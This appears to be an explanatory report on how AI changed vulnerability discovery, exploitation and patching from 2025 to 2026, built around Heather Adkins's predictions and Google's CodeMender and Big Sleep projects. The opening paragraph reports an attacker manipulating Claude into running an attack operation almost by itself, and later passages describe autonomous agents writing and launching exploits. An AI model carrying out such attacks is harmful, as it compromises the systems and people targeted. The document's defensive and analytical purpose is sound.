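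One major attack within the six months came close to what Adkins and Evron had described. In September 2025, an attacker manipulated Claude into running an operation almost by itself and finished in a few weeks what might have taken a team of hackers months, according to Global Initiative. Attacks were also getting faster in other ways. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group. SiliconANGLE reported figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, showing that the median time for this fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such a quick handover is surely automated, but ordinary software can do that without AI.

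Cyber defense had not broken by late February 2026, so on the fairer test the warning had failed. In its report that month, GTIG described attackers as only "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help develop malware and other tools. According to The Register's *AI agents can't yet pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, found that AI could help criminals at many stages of an attack but could not yet carry one out entirely on its own.

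### What came late

The ability to find and exploit flaws on a huge scale became public less than six weeks later, on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote exploits for many. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Fuzzing might still have outperformed many AI agents in August 2025, but it had missed this flaw.

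The total comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can check parts of it. The makers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg have fixed those flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew at the time without revealing the flaw now.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 other large organizations and more than 40 smaller or more specialized ones, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Google was one of the launch partners, and Adkins gave the company's statement on the project. The first known model with these abilities therefore went to defenders, an outcome not anticipated in the August warning.

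In May 2026, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. GTIG told the tool's makers, and thought it "may have prevented" the attack.

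GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but its published evidence is stronger for the writing. The script was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score, as one would expect from a language model, but these don't show who or what found the flaw. GTIG also argued that the flaw came from the programmer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that language models are good at noticing and fuzzers are not. A person could have noticed it too. The headline of Rowe (2026), *Google Reports a First*, nevertheless stated without qualification that hackers had used AI to identify the flaw.

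Speed became a more obvious problem over the summer. GTIG described a criminal who broke into an organization's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used an AI coding chatbot and prepared instructions to build a team of agents there. CyberInsider reported that the criminal then launched a large campaign to steal passwords and other credentials, all in less than six hours. ITPro quoted Google's researchers as expecting criminals to choose attacks "faster than we can respond to". Adkins and Evron had given a very similar warning a year earlier.

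In September, GTIG's broader analysis, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Kovacs (2026) reported that the flaws AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. These findings support the general direction of the warning. But defenders find many of these flaws and may be aiming their AI tools at the most dangerous code, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are gaining.

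By November, Google was reporting that attackers increasingly used teams of autonomous AI agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one of these systems, apparently exploit_agent, also launched its attacks without human involvement. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both government-backed hackers and criminals were adopting generative AI. This is the hospital problem from the invented example, with software now doing the attackers' part. It came about nine months after the deadline, but within the 18 months Adkins had mentioned in December, if she was counting from then.

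The general breakdown had not happened by early December 2026. Attackers were still mostly using known, unfixed flaws, as GTIG's John Hultquist had observed. Adkins and Evron were right that AI would speed up exploitation, but their timeline was too early, both for when attackers would benefit and for when defenders would be overwhelmed.

### The best case for each side

Attackers can act on an AI's work immediately. If an exploit fails, they lose a few minutes and try another. A faulty patch may force a hospital to turn patients away, so hospitals test patches before installing them, which gives attackers time. Many companies became more nervous about automatic updates after a faulty one from the security firm CrowdStrike caused widespread outages in 2024. Hultquist's remark fits this side of the argument, because attackers hardly need AI to discover new flaws while so many old ones remain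 unfixed, and AI lets them exploit the old ones on more machines before anyone responds.

Defenders have an advantage because repairs last. Once OpenBSD's developers fixed the 27-year-old flaw, it became useless against everyone who installed the patch, however good the attackers' AI might be. Software makers can also search their code before releasing it, when attackers usually can't see it. They have also had early access to some of the best models. In October 2026, Anthropic widened that access to include more security professionals and a newer Mythos model. The company had warned in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, so the head start will help only if the repairs reach people's machines first.

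## How does she think software should be repaired when AI finds flaws faster?

Adkins wants developers to write fewer flaws and businesses to install fixes automatically. She said most of this on IST's podcast in December 2024, some months before Google started building CodeMender, its AI agent for writing patches. She estimated that companies had already been struggling to keep up with patches for five to ten years, and she expected AI to lengthen the backlog. She thought they had to stop setting aside a large part of their workforce to test and install updates, though she would not "pretend to understand every enterprise's challenges".

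### Fewer flaws and automatic updates

Her first remedy is to catch flaws while the programmer is still typing. If someone writing in C creates a buffer overflow, their tools should point it out immediately. Failing that, a fuzzer should catch the crash before release. She also wanted AI to steer programmers toward ready-made code that is safe by default for difficult jobs such as cryptography, because a function they write from scratch may be flawed. She thought five more years of research could make all this possible, which would leave fewer patches to install.

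Google Cloud has since moved in this direction. Chris Betz and Ruchi Shah, who work on its security, say they have embedded specialized AI agents in the company's development process to protect code as people write it. This is Google's own account, but the design is close to what Adkins described.

Old code will still need patches, which automatic updates can deliver. Adkins knew that the CrowdStrike outage had made people nervous about these updates. She answered that businesses can update safely if they prepare for failure, for example with automatic rollback, which returns a computer to the previous version of the software when the new one goes wrong. Her answer is sensible but incomplete, because CrowdStrike's update stopped many computers from starting properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Rollback would have helped only if it worked on a computer in that state.

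She tells her teams at Google that systems will be "relatively self healing" by 2050. Such a system would notice that it was under attack, work out which vulnerability the attacker was using, and either patch the flaw itself or fetch an update that the vendor had just released. Reiner, the host, was surprised that she thought it would take so long. She replied that engineers would build the technology sooner and small deployments would come earlier too, but business procedures, regulators' audits, and the need to convince practitioners that it was safe would slow wider adoption. An auditor might object, for example, if a bank had to show who approved each change to its payment system and the system had changed itself.

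### What she would let an agent do

Adkins said on the same podcast that, in security work generally, she thinks of an AI agent as a replacement for one module in an existing program. For example, an agent could take over a monitoring system's lookups of suspicious files in VirusTotal, Google's malware-analysis service, and interpret the results. She said people frighten themselves by imagining that the same agent would go on to download hacking tools and attack another machine. She would keep it to a narrow role, much as a radiologist would want an assistant that interprets X-rays but doesn't chat with friends on Facebook.

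A narrow role also lets companies measure how well the agent does its job. Adkins wanted them to compare its accuracy with that of the people using it and rely on it more as the results improved. She pointed out that human analysts make mistakes every day, yet nobody complains to her about their error rate. Until the results justify more trust, she would keep "a human on the loop" and let the agent assist without making independent decisions. She expected this stage to last for quite some time, although she would happily let an AI approve ten-dollar expense claims now.

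These rules are harder to apply to repairs than to expense claims. A company can easily restrict an agent to proposing changes in one part of a program. Measuring the agent's performance takes longer, because a bad patch may pass every test and still cause a fault that a customer discovers months later.

### How CodeMender writes a patch

Google's main attempt at the problem is CodeMender, an agent that Popa and Flynn (2025) announced that October in *Introducing CodeMender*. It runs on Google's Gemini models and first looks for the cause of a flaw, using a debugger, a code browser and other analysis tools. In one of their examples, a program crashed after writing past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how it tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. A hasty programmer might have only added a length check at the point of the crash, leaving that mistake in place.

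After CodeMender identifies a likely cause, it writes a patch and checks it. It can use fuzzing and differential testing, which runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. A separate language model also compares the two versions of the code to look for anything the patch might have broken. If a check fails, CodeMender revises its work. Only patches that pass go to a human researcher, who reviews each one before Google sends it to the project.

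Checking matters more here than it did for Big Sleep. A crash is good proof that a flaw exists, but an agent could stop the crash without making a good repair, for example by deleting the feature. The agent also has to show that everything else still works, relying partly on the project's own tests and partly on another model's judgment. Popa and Flynn acknowledged that mistakes could have serious consequences and said they were being cautious.

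In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including one with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn did not break the fixes down by severity or say how many maintainers rejected, so the total shows that the agent can produce acceptable patches but not how reliably it does so.

CodeMender can also strengthen code that has no known flaws. Google used it to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler adds checks to stop the program from reading or writing outside a buffer's bounds. In 2023, attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn wrote that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, unexploitable. This is much closer than the 72 individual fixes to what Adkins has been asking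 for, because it addresses a whole class of mistakes without requiring programmers to rewrite the library in another language.

Adkins and Four Flynn presented Google's work in March 2026 at [un]prompted, a new AI security conference that Gadi Evron opened. Flynn is a Google security vice president and one of the two people who announced CodeMender. Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026* describes their talk as covering two integrated projects, Big Sleep and CodeMender. The projects complement each other because a repair agent can start from Big Sleep's crashing input and run it again to test the finished fix.

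Customers can now use CodeMender on their own code as a managed service, according to Google Cloud's *Now in preview*. They can choose among Google's models, and Google has promised to add other companies' models. Human review is still part of the design, but customers now do it. Their developers approve and apply the patches from their usual programming tools, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. This fits Adkins's rule about human oversight if the developers have time to read what they approve.

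### From VulnOps to self-healing networks

Adkins, Evron and Schneier had gone further in their October 2025 essay, republished on Schneier on Security. They sketched four overlapping phases of AI-assisted defense without dating them.

In the first phase, AI changes the work of people who look for vulnerabilities. The authors compared this with reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. Reverse engineering was slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro made it accessible to many more people. They expected AI to do the same for bug hunting and free experts for problems that need creativity.

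The second phase is **VulnOps**, a standing function in an organization that uses AI to continuously find and fix vulnerabilities. The name imitates DevOps, which brings together the people who write software and those who run it. Large research teams were already building permanent systems around their AI tools, and the authors thought these might become products that ordinary companies could buy or run themselves.

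Software development changes in the third phase, which they called continuous discovery and continuous repair. Many companies already run automatic tests each time a programmer submits a change. An AI would also search the change for vulnerabilities and patch them before the software reached any customer. This is Adkins's 2024 idea of catching errors early, except that the AI now fixes the errors as well as pointing them out. They thought testing suppliers' products carried less risk, and suggested that companies might try AI discovery there first.

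The last phase is the self-healing network, in which organizations find and patch flaws in the software they run, including software they bought from someone else. Suppose a hospital's agent finds a flaw in its X-ray software and repairs it that night, so the hospital is protected weeks before the vendor would have acted. If the images come out wrong the next morning, the vendor can reasonably say that the hospital altered the product. The vendor's next official update may also conflict with the repair or remove it. Adkins and her co-authors thought such patches would improve security, but listed correctness, compatibility, liability, the right to repair and relations with vendors as open questions.

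The self-healing system that Adkins described in 2024 had the easier option of fetching the vendor's update. This avoids most of the legal trouble but leaves the hospital waiting for the vendor.

### FFmpeg and the burden on volunteers

Adkins gave her 2024 advice with businesses in mind, which have staff and budgets. Much of the software they run comes from volunteers, who have to deal with the flaws AI finds in it. In late 2025 the developers of FFmpeg, the audio and video software in which Big Sleep had found vulnerabilities, complained publicly about how Google was treating them.

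Paxton-Fear (2025), in *DevSecConflict*, counted 13 flaws that Big Sleep had found in FFmpeg. The one that started the argument, CVE-2025-59734, was in code for playing an obscure video format from LucasArts games. It was a use-after-free, meaning the program gives up a piece of memory and later writes to it, possibly overwriting other data now stored there. According to Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, then asked on X whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to search "people's hobby code" with AI and expect volunteers to do the repairs.

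Their grievance was reasonable. Google relies heavily on FFmpeg, but had paid only for finding its flaws, not for fixing them. Its reports came with a 90-day deadline and, as PiunikaWeb (2025) noted, no ready-made patches. Since July 2025 Project Zero had also been announcing, within a week of each report, which project was affected and when its deadline would expire. These early notices left out the technical details, though some coverage gave the impression that Google was publishing the flaws themselves after a week. The notices still put unpaid people under public pressure, mostly over problems of low or medium severity.

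Jacobs explained in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* that the developers used "CVE slop" to describe a stream of automated reports, all presented as equally urgent. The paperwork could take longer than the engineering. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a component of nearly every operating system and browser, stepped down because of the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay. He had earlier complained of Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers". FFmpeg said it had lost one of its best engineers in the same way.

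Google's defenders had good arguments too. A deadline hurries software makers along and lets users eventually hear about an unrepaired flaw, so they can stop using the program. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing this information serves the public even when it adds to maintainers' work. The game's age is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can send a *Rebel Assault II* file to people who don't own the game, as long as their copy of FFmpeg includes the old decoder and opens whatever arrives. Google's reports were also genuine, unlike many that curl, another volunteer project, had been receiving.

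The developers mainly wanted Google to send a patch as well, and none of this explains why it couldn't. Google had announced CodeMender more than three weeks before the argument began.

Google has since moved closer to them. In March 2026 it committed new funding to open-source security. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, described the commitment as part of a shift from identifying threats to solving them. In July Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explained that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it sends the crash details and relevant code to CodeMender and attaches any resulting patch to the report. Google's engineers review each patch during beta testing, and projects can opt out.

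This would not have settled the FFmpeg dispute, which was about Big Sleep. The new patches accompany flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds, and Kilian and Ingram announced no change to disclosure deadlines. Google also withholds CodeMender's patches from projects that refuse AI-generated code, and Paxton-Fear lists FFmpeg among them. If FFmpeg keeps its policy, a person will still have to write the fix. Kilian and Ingram accept that maintainers have reasons for these rules. Many have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

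Other companies have shown that they can send repairs along with their reports of flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) described a project in which the security firm's engineers had proposed 64 changes to open-source projects by June. Maintainers had already accepted 37 of them. The changes included new tests and features that the maintainers had been meaning to add. More than 30 projects had joined, so the volunteers who maintain them evidently welcome this kind of help.

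### The April 2026 briefing

Adkins returned to the subject in April 2026 as a contributor to the "AI Vulnerability Storm" briefing, which advised security chiefs on how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model. She was responsible for only part of it. Lee recalls in *The Mythos CISO Briefing* that he, Evron and Rich Mogull produced the 30-page draft in three nights, with more than 60 contributors.

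They listed 11 actions in order of urgency, each with a starting date and a time frame. The first was to have AI agents look for flaws in the organization's own code, which Lee thought a company could do the same day. The tools he suggested include one from Knostic, Evron's company. The sixth was to update the organization's risk estimates and what it reports to its directors. VulnOps came last because it would take longest. Even so, they advised readers to treat long-term goals as "a quarter away at most".

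Much of this agrees with Adkins's earlier advice. VulnOps comes from the essay she wrote with Evron and Schneier six months earlier, and all three worked on the briefing. The briefing's warning that attackers can use AI to turn any patch into an exploit strengthens her case for automatic updates. Like Adkins, Lee thinks the main obstacle is organizational, because companies designed their procedures for quarterly software releases and regulations that take months to change.

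In 2024 Adkins said self-healing systems might not arrive until 2050 because businesses, auditors and practitioners would be slow to accept them, but the briefing calls for many of the same people to change their habits within weeks. Setting up a VulnOps team is a much smaller job than building software that repairs itself, so she could hold both views without contradiction. But an organization that uses agents on its code today has had little chance to measure their performance, a step she recommended, and would need to keep people checking the results.

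The work may also be expensive. Lee argues that AI has made continuous searching affordable for organizations that could not pay for it before. Three months later, Kilian and Ingram judged that continuously scanning large codebases with the most advanced models was still too expensive for most open-source projects to do themselves. A large bank can perhaps pay for its own VulnOps team, but the volunteers who write some of its software would need outside funding for one.
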